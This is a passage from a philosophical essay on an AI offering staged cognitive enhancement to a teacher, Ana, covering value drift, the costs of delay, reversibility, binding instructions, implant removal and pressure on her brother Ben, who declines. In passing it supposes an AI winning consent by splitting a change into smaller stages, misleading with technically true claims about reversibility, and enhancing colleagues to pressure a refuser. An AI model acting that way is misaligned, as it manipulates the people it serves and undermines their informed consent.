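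Bostrom and Ord are more optimistic about improving on evolution. A larger brain used to consume scarce food and make birth more dangerous, but many people now have plenty to eat and access to Caesarean sections. Evolution also favoured whatever helped people leave descendants, which is not the same as what makes their lives go well. These points show that better minds than ours are possible, but not that we can reach one by altering a single part. Yudkowsky worries about such alterations, and asks whether a second change will work as well as the first and whether a sixth will exhaust whatever tolerance the brain had left.

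The AI should therefore test the stages in combination. Ana would learn little from a trial of the fourth stage in unenhanced people, because her brain would already have changed three times. Testing is easier if everyone takes the five stages in the same order, because there are then only five enhanced states to study, instead of the 31 that are possible when people can mix stages freely.

Gradual enhancement is not always safer than sudden enhancement. Yudkowsky's essay *Changing Emotions* considers what it would take to turn a man into a female version of himself, brain included. Doing it all at once might replace him with someone else. But a gradual change needs intermediate stages that work as minds, and evolution never selected for those. His memories raise a further difficulty, because he formed them with brain circuits that would no longer exist in the same form. One commenter, a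 trans woman, rejects the essay's assumption that gendered behaviour is wired into the brain at birth. Even if she is right, the point about intermediate stages holds, because it applies to any large change in how a brain is organised.

Ana might decide to stop after any stage of her enhancement, so each stage has to leave her with a mind she could live with for good. If two stages worked well only together, the AI should combine or redesign them. Sweden faced a similar problem in 1967, when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. It made the change overnight because a gradual one would have been a disaster.

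### Drift

Even if every stage is safe, Ana may end up somewhere she would never have agreed to go. Suppose each stage leaves 90 per cent of her commitments in place, and she approves every stage when she comes to it. How much of the first Ana remains depends on which commitments change:

| Commitments replaced at each stage | Original left after 3 stages | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tenth every time | 90% | 90% | 90% |
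| A random tenth of those she has now | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| A new tenth of the original ones | 70% | 50% | 0% |

These percentages weight all commitments equally, but Ana could keep 99 out of 100 and lose the one that mattered most to her.

Ana's approval of every stage doesn't amount to approval of the total change. If each stage changes a random tenth of her commitments and she is willing to change up to a fifth, she will accept each stage when she compares it with the one before. But 81 per cent of her original commitments remain after two stages and 73 per cent after three, so the original Ana would have stopped at two.

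Smaller stages can make this worse. Ten stages that each change 5 per cent of Ana's commitments leave 60 per cent intact, almost the same as five stages that each change 10 per cent. If she refuses any stage that changes more than 7 per cent, she will turn down the five large stages and accept the ten small ones. An AI that wanted her agreement could get it by dividing the change into smaller stages, and could describe this as caution.

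Drift isn't always bad. Many people of sixty have lost more than 40 per cent of what they cared about at eighteen, and are glad of it. But those changes came from work, friends, grief and chance, and no single adviser planned them. With the five stages, one system designs every step and asks for approval from a person it has already altered. It may also be hard to turn back. Yudkowsky writes, "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* discusses the "rational irreversibility" of some transformative changes, after which a person's new values give her no reason to return.

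A written statement of Ana's original values would reveal drift only if she compared every stage with it, because if she rewrote it after each stage, the comparison would always look reassuring. She can't use the statement to judge whether a change was an improvement. It will also leave out whatever she took for granted, since few people would think to write down, for example, that they enjoy their brother's jokes.

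A fixed pause gives slow effects time to appear. But Ana would already have her new standards during the pause, and a long one, such as three months, might just make them feel normal to her.

Outside reviewers can notice changes that she misses. Ben might see that she has become impatient with slow pupils, and her priest might notice that she now talks about prayer in the past tense. But Ben may simply dislike enhancement, and the priest obviously has an interest in her keeping her faith. Neither can know what the change feels like to her. If reviewers went through the same five stages, their standards might shift along with hers.

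These checks are most useful together, just before the fourth stage. By then about 73 per cent of Ana's commitments would remain if the changes were random, and she could still undo every change. The reviewers would give her their evidence, and she would decide.

### The case against delay

Many reasons for waiting may reflect only a preference for what people already have. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. When the researchers offered six combinations of reliability and price, 60 per cent of customers with the reliable supply chose to keep it, and 58 per cent of those with the unreliable supply chose to keep theirs. Fewer than 6 per cent of either group chose what the other group had.

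Their "reversal test" is a way to detect this bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to raise people's intelligence, we ask whether it would be good to lower it. If she thinks both changes would be bad, she needs to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side, since this is true of few points on a long scale. Without an explanation, we should suspect status quo bias.

We can apply the test to the length of a wait. Suppose the AI proposes twelve months between stages and thinks both six months and two years would be worse. It then has to explain why twelve is right. It would need a reason such as nearly all the side effects in earlier users having appeared within ten months, rather than just a sense that a year sounds responsible.

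Bostrom and Ord also have a "double" version of their reversal test, in which a poison in the water is about to cause mild brain damage and a safe, permanent therapy would exactly offset it. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear, which will leave them cleverer than they originally were. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. But then it seems they should have wanted the same improvement even if there had never been any poison.

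If an infection threatened to weaken Ana's memory as much as the first stage would improve it, few people would make her wait a year for that stage. If the infection later cleared up, few would dull her memory for a year while she and her school prepared for the improvement. So it is hard to see why a healthy Ana should wait a year for a safe first stage.

The argument is weaker for the later stages. Bostrom and Ord assume that the therapy is medically safe, which removes the main reason to wait for evidence, and the people in their story live with the therapy for years before it makes them cleverer than they were. They consider only consequences, so the test can't replace Ana's consent. They also say the test is less conclusive for very large changes. It also applies to increases or decreases in a single quantity, whereas Ana might gain memory and lose her faith.

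Waiting has a cost that is easy to overlook because nobody sees an accident. If 2 per cent of a group die each year, 18 per cent of them will be dead before a ten-year wait is over. We can weigh this sort of cost against the value of learning more. Suppose enhancement is worth 30 points a year to a person with 30 years left to live, and there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden defect that would leave her 40 points a year worse off than she is now. If there is a defect, each year of watching earlier users has an even chance of revealing it. Waiting for one year then saves her, on average,

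0.10 × 0.5 × 40 × 30 = 60 points

and costs her roughly 30. If that year brings no bad news, the chance of a defect falls to about 5 per cent, so a second year saves and costs about the same. A third year isn't worth it. For someone with only 15 years left, even the first year just breaks even. A single waiting period for everybody would therefore be too short for some people and too long for others, and the old would lose most from a long one.

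Someone still has to try each enhancement first. Agar raises this problem for treatments that might greatly extend life. He expects few healthy, comfortable people to risk their remaining years in an early trial, so researchers would end up paying the poor and desperate to do it. Better-off people could then wait and learn from the volunteers' injuries. The AI could reduce this unfairness by refusing to pay early volunteers and by promising them lifelong care.

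Delay would do far more harm if enhancement could keep people alive. The philosopher John Danaher objected to Agar that radical enhancement might be the only way to avoid death, in which case people could sensibly risk their identities for it. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar defends parents who prefer human children to posthuman ones, but adds that if posthuman children were the only way to avoid the apocalypse, he would say "go for it". So even Agar thinks a large enough benefit can outweigh his worries.

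Bostrom and Ord add that we are bad at imagining the benefits of enhancement. They picture a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of ours, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen music or literature. Fekete thinks the growth of machine intelligence makes enhancement urgent, because enlarging our own minds might be the only way to benefit from AI and still decide what it is for. Both arguments support research and wide access, but they don't give Ana a reason to skip a three-month pause.

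### Who sets the pace

Ana may go as slowly as she likes, because each stage needs her permission. She needs the AI's help to go faster, and the AI can decline to carry out a stage that nobody has tested. But once she understands a tested stage well enough to authorise it, making her wait longer for her own good is hard paternalism.

Ana could also set herself a minimum wait between stages. Suppose that before the first stage she asks for at least three months, and after the second she wants to cut this to a week. The AI should probably keep to the three months. The earlier Ana made the rule for this situation, and following it does the later Ana little harm unless she is seriously ill. If the minimum were thirty years, following it would let the earlier Ana block further enhancement for what might be the rest of her life.

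Other people may still set Ana's pace for her. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes deliberation, which includes working out what we want and talking through disagreements, from competition, which includes making money, campaigning and fighting wars. Competition pushes people to change in whatever ways help them win. Christiano wants people to be able to change in ways they choose, regardless of who is winning.

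Suppose Ana and a colleague are competing for the same job. Each would rate the outcome at 80 if both took the stages of enhancement slowly and at 60 if both hurried. If only one hurried, that person would rate it at 90 and the other at 40. Each does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and end up with 60. Nobody has forced either of them, but both would have preferred that they both go slowly.

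They could agree on a minimum pause. On a larger scale, Christiano considers stopping competition until people have finished deliberating, but thinks this would be hard because it would mean halting much economic development as well as war. He prefers to let competition continue while separating it from deliberation. Each person would have an aligned AI to earn money and keep her safe while she deliberated at her own pace. He thinks people should become much smarter only slowly, because the moral changes we trust most come from many people talking, making small adjustments and raising new generations.

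Ana's income would then depend on her AI's goodwill instead of on how quickly she went through the stages. Competition also corrects some mistakes, since communities that reason badly tend to lose influence. Participants in the discussion of Christiano's proposal disagree about whether a few people or nearly everyone would go astray without that pressure, and one sees little evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread.

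Christiano recognises that persuasion is harder to separate out. Ana needs to talk to enhanced people to learn what the later stages are like, but they may be much better at persuading her than she is at resisting. Fear of this could make her hurry her own enhancement just to keep up with them in an argument. Someone who negotiates slowly can also find that the other side has become far more powerful before they have agreed on anything. Christiano thinks people would do better to promise each other fair treatment while nobody knows who will end up with more power. For Ana and her colleague, that means agreeing on the pause before either of them takes the first stage.

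## Reversibility and the right to stop

Ana has less to fear from a fast pace if she can go back afterwards. Reversibility is how far a person can return to an earlier state after a change. The policy institute RAND Europe includes it in its recommendations on brain–computer interfaces. But the neuroethicists John Shook and James Giordano call reversibility "the core problem, not the easy answer", because enhanced people may not want to go back even if they can.

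### Four things that might return

People use "reversible" to mean different things. They may mean that a surgeon can remove the device, that the person's abilities can return to what they were, that her values can do so too, or that she can return to her old social position, with the same job and friends.

Suppose Ana's third stage is a memory implant, and she asks a surgeon to remove it. What she gets back depends on how long she has had it and what happened in the meantime:

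| When the implant comes out | Her unaided memory | Her faith | Her job |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a week | As before | As before | As before |
| After two years that dulled her response to prayer | Perhaps weaker, from disuse | May return along with the response | A colleague has it |
| After two years in which she accepted an argument against God | Perhaps weaker, from disuse | Probably doesn't return, because she remembers the argument | A colleague has it |

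The operation is equally successful in all three cases. In the last case, it might even leave Ana worse off than if she had kept the implant. If following the argument took more memory than she now has, she would remember its conclusion but could no longer check it.

Returning to an earlier level of ability can also be the harm itself. A diving accident in 2010 left Ian Burkhart paralysed from the chest down, and he later became the first person to try a brain implant designed for hand control. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he regained the ability to move his arm but lost it again after surgeons removed the implant in 2021 because of an infection.

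The American company Second Sight sold a retinal implant, the Argus II, that gave some blind people a crude form of artificial vision. The company stopped making the implant in 2019 and nearly closed in 2020, when more than 350 people had its devices. If a device failed, its owner could no longer count on a repair and might lose the vision while the electrodes stayed in her eye.

The social effects of an enhancement can also benefit a person after she stops using it. A student who stops taking an enhancement drug after her final exam keeps her degree. So an AI that tells Ana the first three stages are reversible has told her very little unless it also explains what would go back to how it was and how long that would take.

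### What a reversible trial is worth

By Ana's present ratings, accepting enhancement with a 30 per cent risk of losing her faith is worth 59, against 50 for staying as she is. A reversible trial ought to be worth more. Suppose that if she is going to lose her faith, the loss will show during the first three stages, and that she would then return to exactly her old life. The bad outcome is now worth 50 instead of 10, and the expected value is

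(0.70 × 80) + (0.30 × 50) = 71.

The option to reverse the enhancement is therefore worth 12 points to her. It also means she should accept the trial however high the risk, because she can't end up below 50.

But Ana will decide whether to go back after she has lost her faith. She then rates her new life at 90 and her old one at 40, so she stays, although nobody has broken a promise to her or stopped her from going back. By the earlier ratings, the bad outcome is again worth 10, and the expected value drops by those 12 points to 59.

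We can put this more generally. Let *d* be the chance that a loss of faith shows in time, and *r* the chance that Ana would then go back. The trial is worth

59 + 12*dr*.

If *d* and *r* are both one half, being able to reverse the enhancement adds only 3 points. The AI can raise *d* by looking harder for early signs, but it can't easily raise *r* without interfering in her decision.

At higher risks, Ana could come to serious harm by wrongly believing that she would go back. If the risk of losing her faith were 50 per cent, accepting with no way back would be worth 45, and she should refuse. Accepting with a way back that she was sure to use would be worth 65. If she accepted for that reason but didn't go back after losing her faith, she would have taken the gamble she should have refused. An AI that expected this, and told her only that she could go back whenever she liked, would mislead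 her even though what it said was true.

The problem arises only when the enhancement changes the values Ana uses to judge it. If the first stage gave her headaches, she would dislike them as much as she does now, and she would stop. A reversible trial protects people well against harms they can still notice and mind. It also partly answers Paul's objection that nobody can value a life she hasn't lived. After three stages Ana would know a good deal about living with a better memory, although she would be judging it with a mind that the stages had altered.

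### Whether an earlier instruction can bind

Ana might try to recover the 12 points by telling the AI, before the first stage, to reverse the enhancement if she loses her faith, whatever she says at the time.

Medicine already has instructions of this sort. An advance directive records what a person wants done if she later becomes unable to decide. Under English law, a directive that is clearly established and applies to the circumstances has the same status as a competent adult's present decision, according to *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry*. A Ulysses contract goes further by authorising others to override the person's later refusal. The name comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be released.

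Psychiatrists and patients have discussed these contracts since the 1970s, mostly for illnesses that come in episodes. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* explains that people write them because they have learned from experience how much harm an episode can do when treatment starts late. Some places in Europe, North America and Australasia now provide for them in law. The main worry is how to be sure that a patient has lost the capacity to decide when doctors act on the contract, since it is meant to let them act early.

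Ana will not lose that capacity. If the enhancement works, she will reason better than she did when she wrote the instruction. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* considers a similar case, in which patients who receive an animal's organ would promise in advance to follow infection controls and never withdraw. It rejects the comparison with Ulysses because these patients don't expect a period of impaired judgment, and Ana doesn't either.

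Some contracts, however, are meant to cover competent people. According to *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, they are usually meant to be enforced when the patient is most likely still legally competent, as when someone with an addiction wants to give in to a craving. So we can't dismiss Ana's instruction just because she will be competent when it applies. We need to consider the reasons she could give both when she writes the instruction and when it applies.

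The earlier Ana can say that she agreed to the trial only because it would end if it made her lose her faith, and that her later refusal comes from the change she was guarding against. If her instruction isn't binding, she can't try the enhancement on terms she accepts, and has less control over her life. She might add that a dulled response to prayer is an impairment, much like an episode of mania, even if it leaves her reasoning intact. But to agree, the AI would have to take a side on whether her religion is true.

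The later Ana can answer that the brain is hers, that she understands the choice, and that she knows from experience what the earlier Ana could only guess. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, defend a position like hers for people with brain implants. A trial participant may agree at the start to have the device removed at the end. Zhao and Lin accept that this consent can be valid when she gives it, but argue that it may not settle the matter years later, once the device has become part of how she acts. They argue that nobody should presume she is less autonomous because her preferences have changed, though they don't claim she is more so. They point out that doctors don't generally enforce an advance directive against a competent patient who has changed her mind.

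The later Ana seems to me to have much the better case if the earlier one is asking for force.

To carry out the instruction, the AI would have to alter a competent adult's memory, and perhaps her religion, while she told it to stop. That would alter her mind without her consent, just as enhancing Ben would alter his. Unlike Ben, she once agreed, but that earlier agreement doesn't make her willing now.

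The restored Ana would probably be grateful, but her gratitude would be no better evidence than Ben's. Ulysses doesn't have this problem, because his crew unties him once the ship has passed the Sirens and he can then judge the arrangement by the standards he had when he made it.

An instruction can still bind the AI if it doesn't ask the AI to use force. For example, Ana could tell it not to carry out the permanent stages for a year if she loses her faith. Like the minimum wait she might set between stages, this limits what the AI does next without changing her brain. She could also ask for the same checks as for drift (her written statement and outside reviewers) before she decides whether to go back.

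The AI could also design the early stages to wear off. Suppose they last a month unless it renews them, and Ana agrees beforehand that it will wait two weeks before renewing them. When the month ends, her old mind returns without the AI doing anything to her. She then decides whether to resume, perhaps after reading a letter from her enhanced self. If her faith returns too, she will refuse to risk it again, and the trial is worth the full 71 points.

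This design has drawbacks. It gives the unenhanced Ana the final decision, but only because of the order in which she and the enhanced Ana decide. It doesn't help if she lost her faith through an argument that she still remembers. And if she begged for a renewal on the last day, the AI's refusal might feel to her much like force. A short trial makes that less likely, because she would have had little time to grow dependent on her new abilities, but it may also end before slow changes appear.

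### What people lose when an implant stops

Evidence about dependence comes mainly from people with implants for illness or paralysis. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the fifteen people in an Australian trial of an implant that warned them of epileptic seizures. Four said it had given them more confidence or control. One of these felt that the device had become part of her, and said "with this device I found myself". Another woman found that the warnings constantly reminded her of an illness she had tried to ignore, and she became depressed. Giving up the same device could be very hard for one person and a relief for another.

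NeuroVista, the company behind the seizure-warning implant, ran out of money in 2013. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes how Rita Leggett, who had lived happily with her implant for three years, learned from her neurologist that it would have to be removed. Zhao and Lin quote Leggett, who appears in the bioethics literature as Patient R, as saying that she lost "a part of me" that "could never be replaced". In a presentation, Gilbert quotes a user with a spinal cord injury who compared losing a device one identifies with to the trauma of the injury.

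*Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a systematic review, found other reports of distress after removal. One patient was confused, disoriented and anxious, and some studies described patients who felt detached from themselves. But in six studies, changes in thinking or behaviour were a reason for removing the device, so keeping an implant isn't always kinder.

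Nobody knows how common severe distress is. Tu (2026), reviewing the safety of implanted brain–computer interfaces, found that studies are small, some share participants, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. Tu counts the loss of functions that people depend on as a harm, and proposes following patients from before the operation until they stop using the device. A few interviews show that removal can be devastating, but we can't estimate how often without such records.

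Removal should also be easier for Ana to bear than it was for Leggett, whose unpredictable seizures came back. Ana would go back to being a healthy teacher with an ordinary memory. But if she had spent ten years in a job that only someone with her new memory could do, an ordinary memory might feel like a disability.

### Stopping without going back

The right to stop is usually simple in medical research. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for such research, lets participants withdraw at any time, and someone who withdraws from a drug trial just stops taking the drug. Leaving an implant study doesn't have to mean losing the device, and Zhao and Lin argue that researchers should ask about the two separately, so that a person can leave the study and keep the device with proper support.

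After the second stage, Ana should likewise be able to continue, stop and keep what she has, or go back. If stopping meant losing everything she had gained, she might agree to the third stage only to protect her new memory, and her consent would be worth little.

The terms for stopping an enhancement can also push people toward stopping or continuing. Zhao and Lin note that the Chinese province of Hubei lists a standard price of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive brain–computer interface. They worry that, without a similar arrangement for keeping one, hospitals may come to treat removal as the default. An AI that believes in enhancement would be more likely to make the opposite mistake and make it easier to stay enhanced than to go back. It should make both equally easy, as far as safety allows.

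Returning to a former position takes help from other people. Ana's school could hold her old job open for a year, as employers do for new parents. The AI can't guarantee that, but it can ask the school before the first stage and tell her the answer.

### Continued support

If a man persuades his neighbour to sell her car by promising to drive her to work, he can't fairly stop a month later. Even if he didn't owe her a lift before, he does now because she gave up her own way of getting there. The AI would acquire a similar duty to Ana if it gave her abilities that needed upkeep and she came to rely on them. Losing them would leave her worse off than if it had never made the offer.

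*What happens after a neural implant study* reports that after a trial ends, some participants continue to get new batteries and software, some have their implants removed, and others live with a device that no longer works. The United States has no uniform rule requiring any support.

People who have lived with implants have now proposed their own rules. The BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026) grew out of a year of online discussions among trial participants, including Burkhart, which two academics helped to run and write up. It covers thirteen areas, and the coalition describes it as a first step towards a code of practice. According to Newsroom America, the coalition asks researchers to maintain devices for a reasonable period after a trial, give people plenty of time to prepare for removal, and set aside money to support those who need the surgery. It also asks researchers to let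 participants see their own brain data and share it with their doctors, which would make it easier for someone else to take over their care.

Some of these recommendations are vague, and they come from a small group. "A reasonable period" may be enough for a device that can come out, but Ana's last two stages are permanent. If they need upkeep, they will need it for as long as she lives. Suppose her supplier has a 3 per cent chance of failing in any year. The chance that it will still be there in forty years is

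0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 30%.

Ana should therefore expect to outlast her supplier, however kind it is. Before the first stage, the AI would need to set money aside and make sure that others knew how to maintain her enhancement and were allowed to do so. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks whether manufacturers should keep their property rights in a device once it has become part of someone's body. If a manufacturer could use those rights to stop anyone else from repairing Ana's memory, money for repairs wouldn't protect her.

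Support also gives the provider power over Ana. The AI should keep maintaining the stages she already has, even if she refuses the next one, stops sharing her data, or tells her friends not to accept the offer.

### Disclosing dependence

Ana has to know about all this before she agrees. In *Recommendations on post-trial responsibility in implantable neural device research*, Higgins, Blakely and colleagues (2026) say that before people join an implant trial in Australia, researchers should tell them whether the plan includes removal, whether all of the device can come out, who will pay and for how long, and which kinds of care will continue. Researchers should also pass on later news about the trial's funding or the company's plans. All fourteen experts who voted supported full disclosure of these arrangements, but the panel, which included no current or former implant users, disagreed about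 exactly what full disclosure requires.

*OUR BCI* adds that researchers should put people in touch with others who have taken part in trials. For Ana, the most useful person might be someone who went through three stages and then went back, since the AI could only describe that experience second-hand.

She also needs a forecast of how likely she is to want to go back, which implant researchers don't usually have to give. If the AI expects only one in ten of the people who lose their faith to choose to go back, the reversible trial is worth about 60 to her, not 71. The AI should tell her this before the first stage, while she still has the values that reversibility is meant to protect.

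## Keeping refusal affordable when others accept

Ana might find it hard to return to her old life after three stages of enhancement. Her brother Ben turned the offer down, so he has nothing to undo, but he can't return to life before the offer either. If enough other people accept, he may end up worse off even though his own abilities haven't changed.

### How a free offer can harm someone who declines it

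An extra option can burden even people who would rather ignore it, as Gerald Dworkin argued in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982). Choosing takes time and information, and other people can blame someone who could have chosen differently. For example, nobody could hold parents responsible for a child's inherited illness when there was no way to foresee it, but once genetic screening exists, people may ask why the parents didn't use it.

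Suppose Ben works in a town archive and forgets where he filed a deed. Today his manager would put this down to ordinary human memory. If he had declined an AI's offer to improve his memory, she could say he forgot because of that choice.

David Velleman makes a related point in *Against the Right to Die* (1992) with the example of a dinner invitation. Once invited, a guest can accept or decline, but he can no longer be absent without having chosen to be. He might be glad to accept and still wish nobody had invited him. Velleman was writing about euthanasia, and he feared that patients with a right to die would have to justify staying alive. Ben has far less at stake, but he can no longer have an ordinary memory without someone asking him why.

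These harms are too small to justify withholding the enhancement from everybody. The offer is worth 9 points to Ana by her own ratings, which is a lot to give up to spare Ben some awkward conversations. The AI can make those conversations rarer by never telling anyone who has received an offer or how they answered. But if the people who accept talk about it freely, Ben's colleagues will guess why he doesn't. A rule against asking would help, like the American law that bars most employers from requesting workers' genetic test results.

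### Coercion, pressure and ordinary cost

Refusing can also cost Ben something more solid than an explanation, and only some of these costs wrong him.

| What happens to Ben | What it is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| His manager will dismiss him unless he accepts, although he does his job as well as ever | Coercion | She threatens to take away something he is entitled to keep |
| She keeps asking when he will catch up, and gives enhanced staff the best work whatever their results | Pressure | She makes refusing more expensive than it needs to be |
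| He goes without a better memory, and loses a pub quiz to someone who has one | Ordinary cost | He misses a benefit that nobody owed him |

Philosophers usually call a proposal a threat if refusing it would leave a person worse off than some baseline, and an offer if it wouldn't. They disagree about whether the baseline is what would normally have happened or what the person has a right to. If archives everywhere came to dismiss staff who refused enhancement, dismissal would be the normal result of refusing, so by the first baseline Ben's manager would not be threatening him. The second baseline seems better here, because under the first a bad practice would stop being coercive once it became common.

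The AI could put pressure on Ben without speaking to him. If it enhanced his colleagues first because it expected this to change his mind, it would be using them to make it harder for him to refuse. One test is whether the AI would have made the same offers in the same order if nothing could change Ben's answer.

Ben can also end up much worse off for refusing even when nobody means to influence him. If he then accepted, his consent could still be valid, just as a cancer patient validly consents to surgery when his only alternative is to die. But the AI would learn very little from Ben's consent about whether the enhancement was good for him, because the AI's other offers might have created the alternative he was escaping.

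### When both accept and both lose

Suppose Ben and his colleague Clara are the only candidates for one promotion, and the AI offers each of them a better memory. The scores below measure how well things go for each of them overall:

| | Clara declines | Clara accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben declines** | Ben 5, Clara 5 | Ben 2, Clara 7 |
| **Ben accepts** | Ben 7, Clara 2 | Ben 4, Clara 4 |

Ben does better by accepting, whether Clara declines (7 against 5) or accepts (4 against 2). The same is true for Clara, so both accept and get 4, when each could have had 5 if both had left their memories alone. The race through the stages between Ana and her colleague had the same structure, but slowing down was enough to fix it. Ben and Clara would both be better off without the enhancement altogether.

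The numbers fit a simple model. A person who accepts loses 1 point, say in time and side effects, and being the only one enhanced moves 3 points from the other person to her. When both accept, neither is ahead, so each ends up 1 point worse off. The 3 points are a positional benefit, meaning one that depends on having more of a good than others do. Similarly, people who stand up at a concert get a better view only until everyone is standing.

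An AI that relies on individual consent could explain everything to Ben and to Clara, use no persuasion, and still get two valid consents to an outcome that neither wants. When Ben accepts because Clara has, his consent shows only that he prefers 4 to 2, not that he prefers 4 to the 5 he had before. The AI would get a more useful answer by asking them together whether they would prefer that neither had the enhancement, and both would say yes.

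Not every gain works like this. In the next table, Clara always gets 7 if she alone accepts, but the effect on Ben varies:

| Kind of gain | Neither accepts | Only Clara accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly positional | 5 each | Clara 7, Ben 2 | 4 each |
| Partly positional | 5 each | Clara 7, Ben 4 | 6 each |
| Shared | 5 each | Clara 7, Ben 6 | 8 each |

The last row might describe an archive with no promotion to compete for, where Clara's better memory helps her find misfiled papers that Ben needs for his history of the village. Ben then benefits from her enhancement even though he refused it himself. A medical researcher who found a cure because of an enhancement would help far more people who had refused.

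To tell these cases apart, the AI has to look at what each person would use the memory for and who else would be affected. It can't tell by asking Clara how much she would gain, since she would give the same answer in all three. It also can't tell from the enhancement itself, because the same better memory may be positional in the week of a promotion and shared for the rest of the year.

### Evidence that people feel pressure

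People already report pressure of this kind, though the evidence is thin. In 2008, 1,400 people in 60 countries answered an informal online poll by the journal *Nature* about drugs for concentration and memory. One in five said they had used such drugs for non-medical reasons. While 86 per cent said that access should be restricted for healthy children under 16, a third said they would feel pressure to give the drugs to their own children if other children at school were taking them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19 per cent of them favoured restrictions and still expected to feel that pressure.

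Readers of a science journal who choose to answer a poll about drugs are not typical parents, and most of them were imagining a situation they had never faced. Franke and colleagues (2013) surveyed 1,145 surgeons at five international conferences about what they had actually done. On an anonymous questionnaire, about 9 per cent admitted having used a prescription or illicit drug to enhance their thinking. The estimate was about 20 per cent with a method that conceals each individual's answer even from the researchers. Surgeons who reported more pressure to perform at work were somewhat more likely to have used drugs for their thinking or mood, but the association was of borderline statistical significance. Pressure to perform is also not necessarily pressure to keep up with colleagues who take drugs, since a surgeon may take modafinil because she is on call for the second night running.

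Forlini and Racine (2009) asked university students, parents and healthcare providers about students' use of methylphenidate. All three groups called it a personal choice and described enormous social pressure to succeed. Ben and Clara's case shows that these views are compatible, since each of them chooses freely even though the other's choice has made that choice necessary.

None of this research shows how many people have taken a drug because their rivals did. It does suggest that an enhancement can put pressure on people before anyone has shown that it works. The students who took methylphenidate in the exam experiment did not do statistically significantly better, but a student who believes the drug is helping her classmates will still feel she is falling behind. An AI could relieve some of this pressure by publishing what each enhancement achieves, including the disappointing results.

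### Rules proposed and in force

The broadest protection for people who refuse enhancement is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its 194 member states adopted in November 2025. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, it recommends that states prohibit "any direct or indirect pressure on individuals to use neurotechnological enhancement". It also recommends that they decide which enhancements are acceptable, which are off limits, and which need strict conditions.

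According to a guide to UNESCO's Recommendation, employers should use neurotechnology only with workers who have actively opted in, and should let them opt out at any time. The guide acknowledges that workplace systems can create implicit pressure and lead to discrimination against people who refuse. It also treats peer pressure among schoolchildren as implicit coercion. Under the Recommendation, nobody should use neurotechnology to improve the performance of healthy children.

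The Recommendation isn't legally binding, and "indirect pressure" could be read very broadly. On the widest reading, Clara would put indirect pressure on Ben by being good at her job, and a state could prevent this only by forbidding the archive to reward good work. It makes more sense to read the rule against indirect pressure as a ban on rewards and penalties that depend on the enhancement itself. The rule may also leave out the drugs that the *Nature* poll asked about, because UNESCO defines neurotechnologies as devices, systems and procedures that interact with the nervous system.

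Opting in doesn't solve Ben and Clara's problem, because both of them would opt in. A more useful provision calls for employers to consult workers and their collective bodies beforehand and decide jointly with them. The archive's staff could then agree that nobody's memory implant would count towards promotion, which would spare Ben a pointless race. Joint decisions can't replace individual consent, though, because a majority might vote for implants, and Ben would still need a veto over what happens to his brain.

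On 2 November 2026, RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces*. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026), the report's nine recommendations include protecting the right to refuse, promoting reversibility and dealing with unequal access early. The report proposes that regulators judge each use of a device separately, asking which ability it affects, who benefits, who carries the risk and whether people can genuinely refuse. That fits the table above, in which the same memory harms Ben in one setting and helps him in another.

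The RAND Europe report identifies schools, workplaces and the armed forces as places where people depend on someone with power over them. It also finds that no current framework covers coercion in competitive settings. Medical device rules deal with safety and data protection rules deal with consent, but as Nexithon Technologies points out, neither helps someone who is officially free to leave the headband off but knows she will lose a promotion if she does. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards an EU Neurotechnology Strategy* likewise finds almost no European Union rules specific to neurotechnology.

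The RAND Europe report is mostly about the future. It draws on nine interviews and a workshop that discussed seven scenarios, and names no employer, school or military unit that uses brain–computer interfaces for enhancement. It also concludes that no interface on sale has reliably taken anyone beyond normal human ability. Nexithon Technologies objects that coercion has already arrived in a more mundane form, through devices that monitor workers' fatigue in aviation and mining. This seems right, and it is a reason to protect refusal now, because workers who can't refuse a headband that monitors their fatigue will struggle to refuse one meant to enhance their abilities.

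California has a binding but much narrower law. From January 2027, its employers may not use AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data or infer their emotions. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), defines neural data as information from measuring a worker's nervous system, and excludes anything inferred from other sources. Employers may still use surveillance tools to ensure safety, and the law exempts some aviation and defence work governed by federal rules or contracts. The penalty is up to $500 for each violation.

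Under this law, Ben's manager could not use an AI headset to find out whose brain had changed. But she could still pay him by the number of deeds he found in an hour. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft describes webcams that track workers' movements and facial expressions to judge whether they are paying attention. The law may not stop that either, because attention isn't clearly an emotional state. The law also has no provision about enhancement or people who decline it, so it helps refusers mainly by making them harder to identify.

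### What the AI could do for a refuser

Without waiting for better laws, an aligned AI could start by making sure that Ben's access to basic services doesn't depend on whether he accepts enhancement. Nobody forces people to own a smartphone, but it can be hard to park a car or log in to a bank without one. Enhancement could gradually become necessary in the same way if, for example, a clinic that the AI ran stopped giving appointments to patients without a memory implant because patients with one were easier to treat. Ben should get the same medical care, legal help and everyday advice as if he had accepted, and get them just as quickly.

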